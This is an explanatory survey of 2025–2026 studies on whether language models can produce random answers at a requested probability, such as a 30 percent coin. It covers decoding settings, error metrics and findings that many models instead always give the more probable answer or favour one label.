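# Can Language Models Sample at a Requested Probability, Such as a Coin That Lands Heads 30 Percent of the Time?

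## What is the model being asked to do, and how is a miss measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces and picks each piece partly at random, so it may give different answers when asked the same question twice. A user can therefore ask for a particular mix of answers instead of a single one. In the simplest case, the user tells the model to answer "1" with probability 30 percent and "0" otherwise. A person could do this by rolling a ten-sided die and answering "1" on three of its faces, but a model working without tools has only the randomness in its own text generation. Most of the evidence on whether a number in the prompt can control that randomness dates from 2025 and 2026.

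People have practical reasons to ask for such a mix. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the examples of random audits, which deter evasion because nobody can predict them, and random sales, which rival shops can't anticipate. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a patrol program that inspects one of four servers each round while an attacker watches. Inspecting each server a quarter of the time limits the attacker to a 75 percent success rate. Under any other mix, the attacker can do better by targeting the server inspected least often.

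### From a number in the prompt to a random draw

A language model writes text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a lone digit usually counts as one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the software that runs the model, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, draws one token with an ordinary random number generator, and appends it to the text. It then feeds the longer text back into the model for the next step. Given the same text, the model computes essentially the same scores each time, so the randomness in a step comes almost entirely from the decoder's draw, which happens outside the model.

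When the reply is a single digit, a 30 percent request means the model must put probability 0.3 on "1" and 0.7 on "0". The score for "0" must then exceed the score for "1" by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A gap of 2 would produce "1" in 12 percent of calls, and a gap of 5 in fewer than 1 percent. The network has to produce the right gap from the words of the request alone, because the decoder does not read the "30" and adjust the scores.

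Sampling is simpler for a conventional game-playing agent, as Gu and colleagues point out. Its network outputs one probability for each available action, and a separate routine draws an action from that list. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, which rarely correspond to whole actions. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the choice between them depends on a later one. A number drawn from a bell curve takes several tokens, and the probabilities for each depend on the digits before it.

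The request should be compared with the model's distribution over finished answers, here called the output distribution. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) formally defines an answer's probability in this distribution as the sum of the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt that state that answer. For a one-token reply, the sum has a single term. When a page of working comes before the answer, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it by calling the model repeatedly.

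Two decoder settings can distort a correct output distribution. One is temperature, a number T by which the decoder divides every score before converting the scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens, this raises the odds of one against the other to the power 1/T. Suppose a model asked to output "1" 30 percent of the time does exactly that at T = 1. It would output "1" in 16 percent of calls at T = 0.5, 20 percent at T = 0.6 (the recommended setting for the Qwen3 models that Gu and colleagues tested), and 40 percent at T = 2. At T = 0, it would never output "1", because the decoder always takes the most likely token. Temperature cannot change which token is more likely. If a model gives "1" a probability of 60 percent when asked for 30, "1" stays above 50 percent at every positive temperature.

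The other setting is truncation, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. One version, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total. If that total is 95 percent, a model that correctly puts 99 percent on "0" and 1 percent on "1" would never answer "1". Foster switched truncation off for the models he ran on his own hardware. He could not be sure it was off for the commercial models, because their providers do not disclose every setting.

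A miss can come from the decoder or from the model's probabilities, and *Heads or Tails* (2025) uses a coin to separate the two. In the first case, the probabilities are nearly right, leaning only slightly toward heads, but the decoder always picks the more likely token, so every reply is "Heads". In the second, the decoder samples at random as it should, but the replies are still off because the probabilities are wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the decoding settings or having access to the token probabilities, since a count of heads and tails is not enough.

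Reasoning complicates this further, because many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Once that chain settles on "0", the final digit is almost certain, so any randomness comes from the earlier reasoning. If three in ten chains ended at "1", the model would meet the request perfectly, even though the final token's probability was never near 0.3. Gu and colleagues therefore judged reasoning models mainly by their answers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) likewise treated its models as black boxes, using only text prompts, text outputs and default settings.

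### Why one answer proves nothing

Suppose a model is asked to reply "1" with a probability of 30 percent and "0" otherwise. Either reply is acceptable, since a perfect sampler would give "0" seven times in ten and "1" the other three. Ordinary test questions have a right answer for each item, but this task, as Xiao and colleagues put it, lacks a ground truth for the single instance. A single reply is wrong only if it is "1" when the request was 0 percent, "0" when the request was 100 percent, or something other than "1" or "0".

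A study needs a rule for counting unusable replies. Arabi and colleagues leave them out of their evaluation counts and report the rate of such replies separately. The choice can change the measured frequency. If a model returns 27 ones, 63 zeros and 10 unusable replies, ones make up 30 percent of the usable replies but 27 percent of all replies.

A perfect sampler asked to return "1" 30 percent of the time and "0" otherwise would return ten zeros in a row about 3 times in 100, but a hundred in a row with a probability of only about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Researchers therefore fix the prompt, call the model N times, and record the share r of calls that produced the answer in question. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, used 100 calls for each requested probability p, with a prompt that stated the probabilities of both "1" and "0". Xiao and colleagues also used 100 calls per request,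 with p going from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, which makes 10,100 calls for one model and one wording. Plotting r against p gives a response curve, which for a perfect sampler follows the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

The standard error for that chance variation is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of calls. At p = 0.3, it is 4.6 percentage points for 100 calls and 1.4 for 1,000. In 95 percent of experiments, a perfect sampler will land between about 21 and 39 percent with 100 calls and between about 27 and 33 percent with 1,000, so a single reading of 25 percent from 100 calls is no evidence of a fault. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 calls, which costs little if the model replies with one digit but much more if it reasons for a page first.

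### Separate calls or one long list

All of this assumes that each draw comes from a fresh conversation, where the model cannot see earlier draws. This protocol is called independent calls. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compares it with batch generation, in which one prompt asks for 1,000 values and the model writes all of them in one response. Yang and Zhang made a similar comparison on a small scale, asking for two, three or ten decisions in one reply.

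In independent calls with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, every draw comes from the same output distribution and no draw can influence another, so only that distribution can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error as a constant plus a chance term that shrinks with the square root of N, the number of calls. More calls shrink the chance term but not the constant, which is the distance between the output distribution and the requested one.

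In a batch, each value depends on the values already written, so a model can reach the requested frequency by keeping count. After seven zeros, for example, it can add three ones to make the share of ones exactly 30 percent. But a model that puts exactly three ones in every list of ten is not drawing at random as requested. Ten independent draws at 30 percent produce exactly three ones only 27 percent of the time, and the rest of the time they produce other counts, such as two, four or occasionally zero. A batch therefore needs a check on the overall frequency and another on the variation between lists and the order within them, while independent calls need only the frequency check.

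Foster, in one of his treatments, and Gu and colleagues, in their sequential tests, made a separate call for each draw but included the earlier draws in the prompt. These experiments resemble a batch because the model can count the earlier draws and adjust the later ones.

The independent-calls protocol matches the situation of a user who asks for one random decision in a new conversation. Good results from batches do not apply to that user.

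### How large is the miss?

For a choice between two answers, the natural measure is the gap between r and p. A model that gives "1" in 7 percent of calls when asked for 30 percent has missed by 23 points. Total variation distance (TV) extends this measure to any number of answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's observed and requested shares. Halving prevents double counting, since every excess on one answer is a shortfall on others. With two answers, TV reduces to |r − p|. If the ten digits 0 to 9 are requested with equal probability, a model that always replies "7" has a TV of 0.9, because it is 90 points over on one digit and 10 points under on each of the other nine. TV ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest error in the probability of any set of answers.

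Even a perfect sampler has an average TV of 0.037 with 100 calls at p = 0.3, because r varies by chance around 30 percent. With 100 calls over ten equally likely digits, the average is about 0.12, because ten shares vary instead of one. A raw TV of 0.12 is therefore excellent for digits but poor for a coin. To account for this, Arabi and colleagues subtract a perfect sampler's average TV for the same number of draws, which they obtain by simulation. The remainder is the excess TV, which is zero when a model does as well as a perfect sampler does on average.

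Excess TV makes scores comparable across tasks, but the subtraction somewhat understates large misses when the number of draws is small. When a miss is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average hardly changes even before the subtraction. The 7 percent model above has a true TV of 0.23, and 100 calls will measure 0.23 on average, but its excess TV is 0.19. At the 500 draws that Arabi and colleagues usually took, the understatement in this example is less than 0.02.

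Other studies instead report goodness-of-fit tests. Such a test computes a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would stray at least as far from the request as the model did. (This p-value is unrelated to the requested probability p.) The model fails if the p-value is below a threshold, which is 0.01 for Zhao and colleagues and 0.05 for Gu and colleagues. But the p-value depends on the number of draws as well as the size of the miss. If a model asked for 30 percent produces 32 percent, the p-value is about 0.66 with 100 draws, 0.17 with 1,000, and 0.00001 with 10,000. With 10,000 draws, the model would therefore fail at either threshold, even though a 2-point miss would not matter for many purposes.

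With 1,000 draws and a p-value threshold of 0.01, a two-way choice at 30 percent fails once the miss exceeds about 3.7 percentage points, so a model at 34 percent and a model at 0 percent both fail. Gu and colleagues report p-values below 10 to the power of minus 300 for ten digits at 1,024 draws. Values that small are conclusive evidence that the model misses, but they don't measure the size of the miss. Passing is weak evidence when there are few draws. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for stopping at 100 draws, and they found that larger samples revealed mismatches that small ones had hidden. They also report the Wasserstein distance with each test result. It measures how far probability would have to move along the number line to turn one distribution into the other. For answers coded as 0 and 1, this distance is again |r − p|.

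### One score for the whole curve

A model may do well at 50 percent and badly at 30, so several studies add up the misses over many requests. Xiao and colleagues sum |r − p| over their 101 requests and call the result STVD, the sum of TV distances. Dividing by 101 gives the average miss, so an STVD of 20 means that the model was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Yang and Zhang take the area between the response curve and the diagonal and multiply it by 4, so that a perfect step response scores 1. They call this score step-similarity, S. In a step response, the model always gives the more probable answer, so r is near 0 for every request below 50 percent and near 1 for every request above.

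These scores need reference points, and simple arithmetic supplies them. The table assumes 100 calls for each request.

| Behaviour | Frequency of "1" at a request of 30 percent | STVD | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | about 30 percent | about 3.1 | about 0.13 |
| Step response | 0 percent | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Fair coin, whatever the request | about 50 percent | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| Always "1" | 100 percent | 50.5 | 2.0 |

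The perfect sampler's score of 3.1 comes entirely from chance, which causes an average miss of about 3 percentage points per request. The step response misses by p when p is below 50 percent and by 1 − p when p is above it. These misses sum to 25.0 if the model always gives the same answer at exactly 50 percent. The fair coin misses by the distance between p and 50 percent, which sums to 25.5, and chance adds about 0.25 to that total. The worst possible score is 76, for a model that always gives the less probable answer.

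In the two middle rows, a model whose answers don't vary by chance (the step response) and one whose answers don't depend on the requested probability (the fair coin) get nearly the same STVD. They also get the same step-similarity, although the fair coin has no step. Their errors are opposite, since the step response never gives the 30 percent answer and the fair coin gives it far too often. The next calculation shows that such matching scores also occur in less extreme cases. These scores measure the size of the error but not its direction, so an STVD in the twenties is hard to interpret without the response curve.

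Foster's summary has the same property. He averages the absolute error over nine requests from 1 to 99 percent and reports the average error expected from chance alone, about 2.5 points with 120 decisions per request and 1.3 with 480. A step response would average between 15 and 21 points on these requests, depending on how the model breaks the tie at 50 percent.

### Adding the direction

A short formula can describe the direction as well. It works with log-odds: the log-odds of a probability p, written logit(p), are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 at 50 percent, −0.85 at 30 percent, +0.85 at 70 percent and −4.6 at 1 percent. The description is

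logit(r) = a + b · logit(p).

A perfect sampler has a = 0 and b = 1. The number a measures label preference, the model's tendency to favor one answer because of the word or digit itself, whatever probability is requested. If a is positive, the model gives "1" too often, and if a is negative, it gives "1" too rarely. The number b measures how strongly the model responds to the requested probability. When b is above 1, the model overreacts and its frequencies move too far toward 0 or 100 percent. When b is between 0 and 1, it underreacts and its frequencies stay too close to 50 percent.

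At a request of 30 percent with a = 0, the observed frequency is 7 percent if b = 3 and 44 percent if b = 0.3. With a correct b = 1 but a label preference of a = 1, it is 54 percent, so the answer that should be in the minority becomes the majority. A label preference shifts the frequency by the most percentage points in the middle of the range. The same preference would turn a request for 70 percent into 86 percent, and a request for 1 percent into less than 3 percent.

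The formula also covers the benchmark cases. The response approaches a step as b grows without limit, a = b = 0 gives a fair coin, and a very large a gives "1" every time. Ignoring chance variation, the STVD summed over the 101 requests is about 14 for b = 3 and about 15 for b = 0.3. Two models with those scores would look equally good in a ranking, even though the first should exaggerate less and the second more.

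For one-token replies, the formula also shows which errors temperature can correct, because dividing the scores by T divides both a and b by T. Setting T = 3 would correct a model with b = 3 and no label preference. A model with a = 1 and b = 1 gives "1" half the time when asked for 27 percent, and no temperature would correct this because the request at which it happens depends only on the ratio of a to b, which temperature doesn't change.

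This is a descriptive aid, and none of the studies named above fitted it to their data. Real response curves may bend or jump in ways that two numbers cannot describe. Log-odds are also infinite where r is exactly 0 or 1, which is a serious problem for steep curves. For example, 100 calls with no "1" are compatible with any output probability up to about 3 percent, and so with a wide range of values for b.

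The number a can also mislead. If "1" always comes first in the prompt, an apparent pull toward "1" may be an order effect, a tendency to choose the answer in a certain position. Foster guarded against this with 12 versions of each prompt, combining three pairs of letters, both assignments of letters to probabilities, and both listing orders. Averaging over such versions cancels the bias in the pooled figures, but the model itself remains biased. A model that always chose the first-listed letter would show a pooled rate of 50 percent at every requested probability, as a fair coin would, even though anyone who knew the order of the letters could predict each answer.

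## Do models simply give the more probable answer?

When one answer is even slightly more probable than the other, many models give that answer almost every time. Yang and Zhang found this when they asked models to choose between "1" and "0" at stated odds. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45 percent of the time, it gave "1" in 2 of 100 independent calls. The chance of a perfect sampler giving "1" so rarely is less than 1 in 10^22.

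They then varied p from 0 to 100 percent. Gemini produced almost no ones for requests below 50 percent and almost all ones for requests above it. Seven other models behaved the same way. For requests between 45 and 55 percent, the share of ones jumped from near 0 to near 1 around the middle in all eight models. A request for 49 percent produced "0" almost every time. At even odds Gemini strongly preferred some words to others, but the preferred word's frequency fell to zero when the request was lowered to 49 percent.

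A hundred calls per request are enough to establish a step, because the errors for requests near 50 percent are about ten times the standard error of a perfect sampler. They are too few to show how rare the less probable answer is, since 2 ones in 100 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The paper is a preprint from a company, Biostate AI, and its coin results rest mainly on one prompt wording. Neither fact casts much doubt on errors of this size in the models tested, but the single wording limits the support for Yang and Zhang's conclusion that the step reflects a fundamental limitation of language models as developers now build and train them.

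### What a step means for the 30 percent coin

A model with a step response almost never answers "1", whether the requested probability is 30, 10 or 1 percent, because it uses that probability only to determine which answer is more probable. If a tax office used such a model to pick 30 percent of returns for a random audit, it would audit almost none of them.

The log-odds formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of what "almost" means here. If Gemini has no label preference, its observed rate of 2 percent at a request of 45 percent corresponds to b = 19. With the same b, a request of 30 percent would produce "1" less than once in ten million calls. If Gemini's true rate at 45 percent was 7 percent, the highest the data allow, b is 13 and "1" would appear about twice in 100,000 calls at a request of 30 percent. The real curve may not follow the formula that far, and 100 calls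 are too few to check it, but a user would see no difference between these rates and zero.

Yang and Zhang first suspected that the temperature setting was the cause. They raised it from the default of 1 to 2, the highest value Google's interface accepts, but the curve was still a step. This is a little surprising at a requested probability of 45 percent. If Gemini had simply drawn one digit, with a 2 percent chance of "1" at a temperature of 1, the chance would have risen to 12.5 percent at a temperature of 2.

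One possible reason so little changed is that the score gap between the two answers is far too large for a temperature of 2 to close. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which examines models standing in for survey respondents, reports gaps above 14 between the two highest-scoring tokens. A temperature of 2 would halve a gap of 14, which still leaves the second token with less than one chance in a thousand. The paper estimates that correcting such a gap would take a temperature near 17. Similarly, a 30 percent coin needs a gap of 0.85, and shrinking a gap of 14 to that size would take a temperature of about 16.5.

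The other possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so a higher temperature may change the wording of the reasoning but not the conclusion.

### Three answers instead of two

If models simply give the most probable answer, they should also do so when there are three possible answers. Yang and Zhang fixed the requested probability of "1" at 40 percent, varied that of "2" from 0 to 60 percent, and assigned the remainder to "0". The most probable answer is then "0" when the requested probability of "2" is below 20 percent, "1" when it is between 20 and 40 percent, and "2" when it is above 40 percent.

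The five models they tested followed the rule in the middle band, where they answered "1" nearly every time. They also followed it when the request was 60 percent for "0" and zero for "2", answering "0" nearly every time. But when the request was 50 percent for "0", 40 percent for "1" and 10 percent for "2", the share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the model. The rule therefore describes their two-way coin much better than choices in general, since a lead of 2 points had decided the answer between two options but a lead of 10 points did not reliably decide it among three. Yang and Zhang suspect a bias against "0", against the last option in the list, or both.

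### When the model has to work out the probability

In many real tasks, the model isn't told the probability and has to infer it. Yang and Zhang took an example from RNA sequencing, where laboratories estimate each gene's activity by counting the short fragments, called reads, that match it. Some reads match two similar genes equally well. In their prompt, 1,000 reads had matched only gene A and 1,500 had matched only gene B. The model had to assign one more read, which matched both, so that the final results would reflect the true activity of the two genes as closely as possible. It could reason first but had to name A or B at the end.

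Based on the counts, the model should answer A 40 percent of the time. All five models calculated this percentage correctly but almost never answered A. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts to make other percentages correct, the answers again switched sharply at 50 percent, from almost never A below it to almost always A above it.

Always choosing B gives the best chance of being right on a single ambiguous read. If 40 percent of these reads come from A, a model that always answers B gets about 60 percent of them right, while a model that mixes its answers in the correct proportion gets only about 52 percent right. But always choosing B distorts the totals. After 1,000 ambiguous reads, a model that does so has 1,000 reads for A and 2,500 for B, so A's share has fallen from 40 to 29 percent. Mixing would have kept it at about 40 percent. The prompt asked for accurate totals and the models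 had already identified the right mix, so they failed at the later step of turning 40 percent into a single answer.

Foster found a similar mismatch between calculation and choice in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so each side should mix its choices in proportions set by the prizes. He read a random sample of 68 replies from four models. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5, the model calculated the correct mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose an action. However, his prompt never told the models to randomize, so these replies are weaker evidence of a sampling failure than the gene-read answers, where the models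 had concluded that they should answer A 40 percent of the time.

Some models also depart from the step in games. In Yang and Zhang's version of matching pennies, the correct frequency of Heads is 40 percent with the prizes in the printed example. When they varied the prizes, the frequencies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 followed a step, but those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed neither a step nor the correct curve. When they recast the game as a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, the models tended to guess what the rival would do next, and their frequencies followed no clear pattern.

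### Eleven models at a request of 70 percent

Zhao and colleagues tested a coin weighted above 50 percent, in a paper published in the proceedings of a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Each call asked for one random number from a Bernoulli distribution with p = 0.7, which gives 1 with probability 70 percent and 0 otherwise. They made 1,000 independent calls to each of 11 models, at temperature 1 and without top-p truncation. They published Wasserstein distances rather than frequencies. For a coin, this distance equals the gap between the observed and requested shares of "1", so a model that always answers "1" should score 0.30.

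Five models scored 0.32, although even a model that always answers "1" overshoots 70 percent by only 30 points. The likely reason is that the study measured distances from a computer-generated reference sample rather than from exactly 0.7. If that sample held 1,000 draws, as the study's reference samples for other distributions did, its share of ones would have a standard error of 1.4 points and would be about 68 percent or lower roughly one time in six. A model that always answers "1" would score exactly 0.32 against a sample with 68 percent ones.

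The table below converts the published distances into frequencies on that assumption. Each distance fits two frequencies, because the model could have given "1" too often or too rarely.

| Model | Distance | Share of "1" if too high | Share of "1" if too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B | 0.32 | 100 percent | 36 percent |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 99 percent | 37 percent |
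| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 97 percent | 39 percent |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.27 | 95 percent | 41 percent |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 86 percent | 50 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.12 | 80 percent | 56 percent |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.02 | 70 percent | 66 percent |

For the models at the top, the higher frequency is almost certainly correct. Five models are unlikely to have all landed on 36 percent, and the study's temperature tests also support it. Zhao and colleagues reran GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, a model at 36 or 37 percent would have dropped to between 5 and 7 percent, and its distance would have risen above 0.6. Both models scored 0.32. At 1.2, the highest temperature tested, Gemma 3 still scored 0.32, while GPT-4o improved to 0.21.

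Eight of the 11 models, then, probably answered "1" at least 95 percent of the time. Small differences between their scores mean little. GPT-4o scored 0.31, 0.26 and 0.31 at top-p settings of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Raising top-p can only let the rarer answer back in, so something other than truncation must have caused the rise from 0.26 to 0.31.

Only Llama 4 Scout passed the statistical test. This doesn't show that it samples well, because it was tested on only one request, and a model that gave 70 percent ones whatever the request would also have passed. Kimi K2's result suggests that the prompt can matter a lot. When Yang and Zhang asked it for two draws in one reply, its first draw followed a near-perfect step, but here it missed the requested probability by little more than half as much as a step would. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, which could also explain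 the difference.

Requesting "1" 70 percent of the time also can't show whether a model is choosing the more probable answer or just favors "1", since most models in Yang and Zhang's tests preferred "1" to "0" even at equal odds. A model that ignored the request and always answered "1" would score the same as one that always gave the more probable answer. The evidence that models respond to which answer is more probable comes from requests for "1" below 50 percent, where Yang and Zhang's eight models switched to "0".

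### Do newer models still do it?

Foster's preprint of November 2026 comes closest to a replication on newer models. He tested three commercial models that are not their makers' flagships (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). No known study has tested a biased coin on a flagship model released in the second half of 2026, or rerun Yang and Zhang's exact prompt on the newer models.

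Foster gave models a choice of two letters. His prompt named one letter with its probability and assigned the remaining probability to "the other letter". The requested probabilities closest to 30 percent were one quarter and one third. The table shows the share of replies that chose the named letter, pooled over all versions of his prompt. There were 480 replies per request for the downloadable models and 120 for the commercial ones.

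| Model | Reasoning | Request 25 percent | Request 33 percent | Request 67 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | on | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | on | 2 | 4 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 21 | 31 | 89 |
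| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | off | 69 | 71 | 89 |

With reasoning on, all six models had a step response. Over the eight requests other than 50 percent, they chose the less probable letter in 52 of 14,400 replies, where perfect samplers would have chosen it in about 2,500. The larger samples also set a tighter limit on the rare answer's true rate. If it never appears in 480 replies, that rate is below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 3 percent for 100 calls. Foster also used different words, letters instead of digits, and both listing orders, so the step cannot be a quirk of Yang and Zhang's prompt.

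A model can choose the more probable answer every time without reasoning. Gemma 4, without reasoning, chose the more probable letter in all 23,040 of its replies to requests for unequal probabilities. This held at every temperature at which at least 95 percent of its replies were valid in an initial screening.

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose the named letter 31 percent of the time when the requested probability was one third, so a test of only that request would make it look like a nearly perfect sampler. But it chose the named letter 18 percent of the time when the request was 1 percent, and 89 percent of the time when the request was two thirds. In that last case, the other letter should have appeared one third of the time but appeared in only 11 percent of replies, so the model came close to one third for the named letter but not for the other one. Turning reasoning on replaced this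 uneven curve with a step and raised the model's average error across all nine requests from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

Nemotron without reasoning breaks the rule altogether. It chose the named letter in 56 percent of replies when asked to choose it 1 percent of the time, and in about 70 percent when asked for one quarter or one third. Arabi and colleagues report an even larger reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model. When asked for a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, it gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8 percent.

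## When do errors lean toward 50 percent or toward a favourite answer?

A model asked for heads 30 percent of the time can also return heads too often. Some models' answer frequencies hardly change when the requested probability does, and others favour one answer at nearly every requested probability. Most of the evidence for these errors comes from older models, small models, and models that answer without reasoning.

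### Four models and four wordings

Xiao and colleagues made the most detailed measurements in 2025, testing Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They told each model in the prompt that it was a sampler with no computer or random number generator. The model had to write an explanation and then give a 0 or a 1.

They described the coin in four ways. One wording gave only the probability of "1", and another gave only the probability of "0". The other two gave both, one starting with "1" and the other with "0". The table shows the STVD for each wording. A perfect sampler would score about 3, and a step response or a fair coin about 25.

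| Model | Only "1" | Only "0" | Both, "1" first | Both, "0" first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.9 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 19.2 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 20.3 |

All four models have a mean STVD of about 20, so they missed the requested probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Llama's error was about as large as a fair coin's when the prompt mentioned only "1", and it halved when the prompt gave both probabilities with "1" first. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, because Llama's mean score had a standard deviation of only 0.15 over five repeated runs.

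The same change of wording did not help every model. Giving both probabilities raised DeepSeek's average score from 18.6 to 22.0 and Qwen's from 19.7 to 20.8. DeepSeek did best when the prompt mentioned only "1", and Qwen when it mentioned only "0". For all four models, when the prompt gave both probabilities, the score was 2.5 to 4.1 points lower with "1" first than with "0" first, although the two prompts describe the same coin.

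### Too many ones

Xiao and colleagues found the direction of Llama's error, which STVD does not show, by having the model judge sets of draws. They used an ordinary computer program to generate 100 draws at each of 11 probabilities from 0 to 100 percent. They then asked Llama whether each set came from a coin with a given probability, trying all 11 in turn. Llama was good at rejecting wrong probabilities for these sets. When it judged its own draws, it often failed to recognise the requested probability, except at 0 and 100 percent. It often accepted a higher probability, which means its draws contained too many ones.

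That test used the wording that mentions only "1", for which Llama's STVD was 25.4. If all of its errors were extra "1" answers, Llama answered "1" in about 75 percent of all calls, compared with 50 percent for a perfect sampler. Extra "1" answers at requests of 50 percent and above can add at most 12.75 to the score, because a model cannot answer "1" more than 100 percent of the time. The rest must come from requests below 50 percent, where Llama would have overshot by at least 25 points on average. A model with a step response would have answered "1" almost never at those requests.

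GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 had a similar bias toward ones under this wording but came closer to the requested probability when it was 50 percent or lower. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1-nano still missed by at least 10 points on average for requests below 50 percent, and Qwen2.5 by at least 16.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that Llama gives too many ones partly because the prompt mentions only "1". Their scores support this, though not conclusively. If Llama had a fixed preference for "1", its error should have persisted when the prompt gave both probabilities, but the error fell by a third to a half. Llama also scored almost the same when the prompt mentioned only "0", as it would if it favoured whichever digit the prompt mentioned. However, the score doesn't distinguish extra zeros from extra ones.

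Foster's results support this. In each request, he stated the probability of one letter, either one third or two thirds. An unbiased model's frequencies for that letter should add up to 100 percent across the two probabilities. Without reasoning, they added up to 120 percent for Qwen3.8 and 160 percent for Nemotron. Foster balanced letters and positions, so a preference for either cannot explain the excess. These models seem to favour the letter whose probability is stated. With reasoning, the sums were 100 and 103 percent, respectively.

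### Models that barely respond to the stated number

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied smaller models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 70 billion in Llama 3.1 70B. They tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions trained further to follow instructions. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, rather than counting replies. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1 and repeated the measurement with 50 different sentences. The models couldn't reason before answering, and chance variation between draws didn't affect the results.

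When the prompt contained no information about the coin, every model favoured heads. The team then added the sentence "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, whatever X was. A base model that always gives heads 70 percent is off by 40 points when the requested probability is 30 percent. The instruction-trained versions did slightly better but still leaned toward heads. They did best when X was 0 or 100, where the task involves no randomness.

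Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same data, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For any given stated percentage, the error did not shrink noticeably as the models grew. This is weak evidence about current commercial models, which are probably much larger and have had extensive further training.

The test also differs from a direct request. The added sentence describes a coin, and the model continues the text without any instruction to choose at random. A base model that predicts "heads" after such a sentence may be reproducing how people write about coins, so the result shows how weakly the number affects its prediction, not a failure to follow an instruction.

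Listing earlier flips of the coin in the prompt had a much larger effect than stating the percentage. As few as three flips reduced the error substantially, and more reduced it further, but some error remained even after 100.

Gupta and colleagues compared this learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A Bayesian observer can start with a belief worth α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails. After n real flips, k of them heads, the observer expects heads with probability (α + k)/(α + β + n). For example, suppose an observer starts at 70 percent, with a belief worth 7 heads and 3 tails. After seeing 30 heads in 100 flips, the observer's estimate is 37/110, or about 34 percent, so little of the starting bias remains.

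The models roughly followed this rule but gave more weight to recent flips. To describe this, the study multiplied both running counts by a factor γ (gamma) before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, every flip counts equally. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version.

In a long list of flips, the newest one has a share 1 − γ of the total weight. This share is 12 percent for the base version of Llama and 53 percent for the instruction-trained version. The fitted rule therefore puts the instruction-trained model's probability of heads at 53 percent or more after every head and at 47 percent or less after every tail. Under this rule, the probability could never settle at 30 percent, however many examples the prompt contained. This may be one reason an error remained after 100 flips. But the rule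 was fitted to sequences in which the coin changed from 75 to 25 percent heads halfway through, and the models might weigh old flips differently when the coin stays the same.

In Arabi and colleagues' coin test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678 when asked for 0.005, which could have the same cause. A model that ignores the requested number and always gives heads about 68 percent of the time would fall within the range that Gupta and colleagues found for base models. But a model that responds correctly to the number and has a very strong bias toward heads, with a = 6 and b = 1 in the log-odds formula, would give about the same value. The second model would give heads more than 99 percent of the time when asked for 30 percent, so measurements at a few other requested probabilities would distinguish the two.

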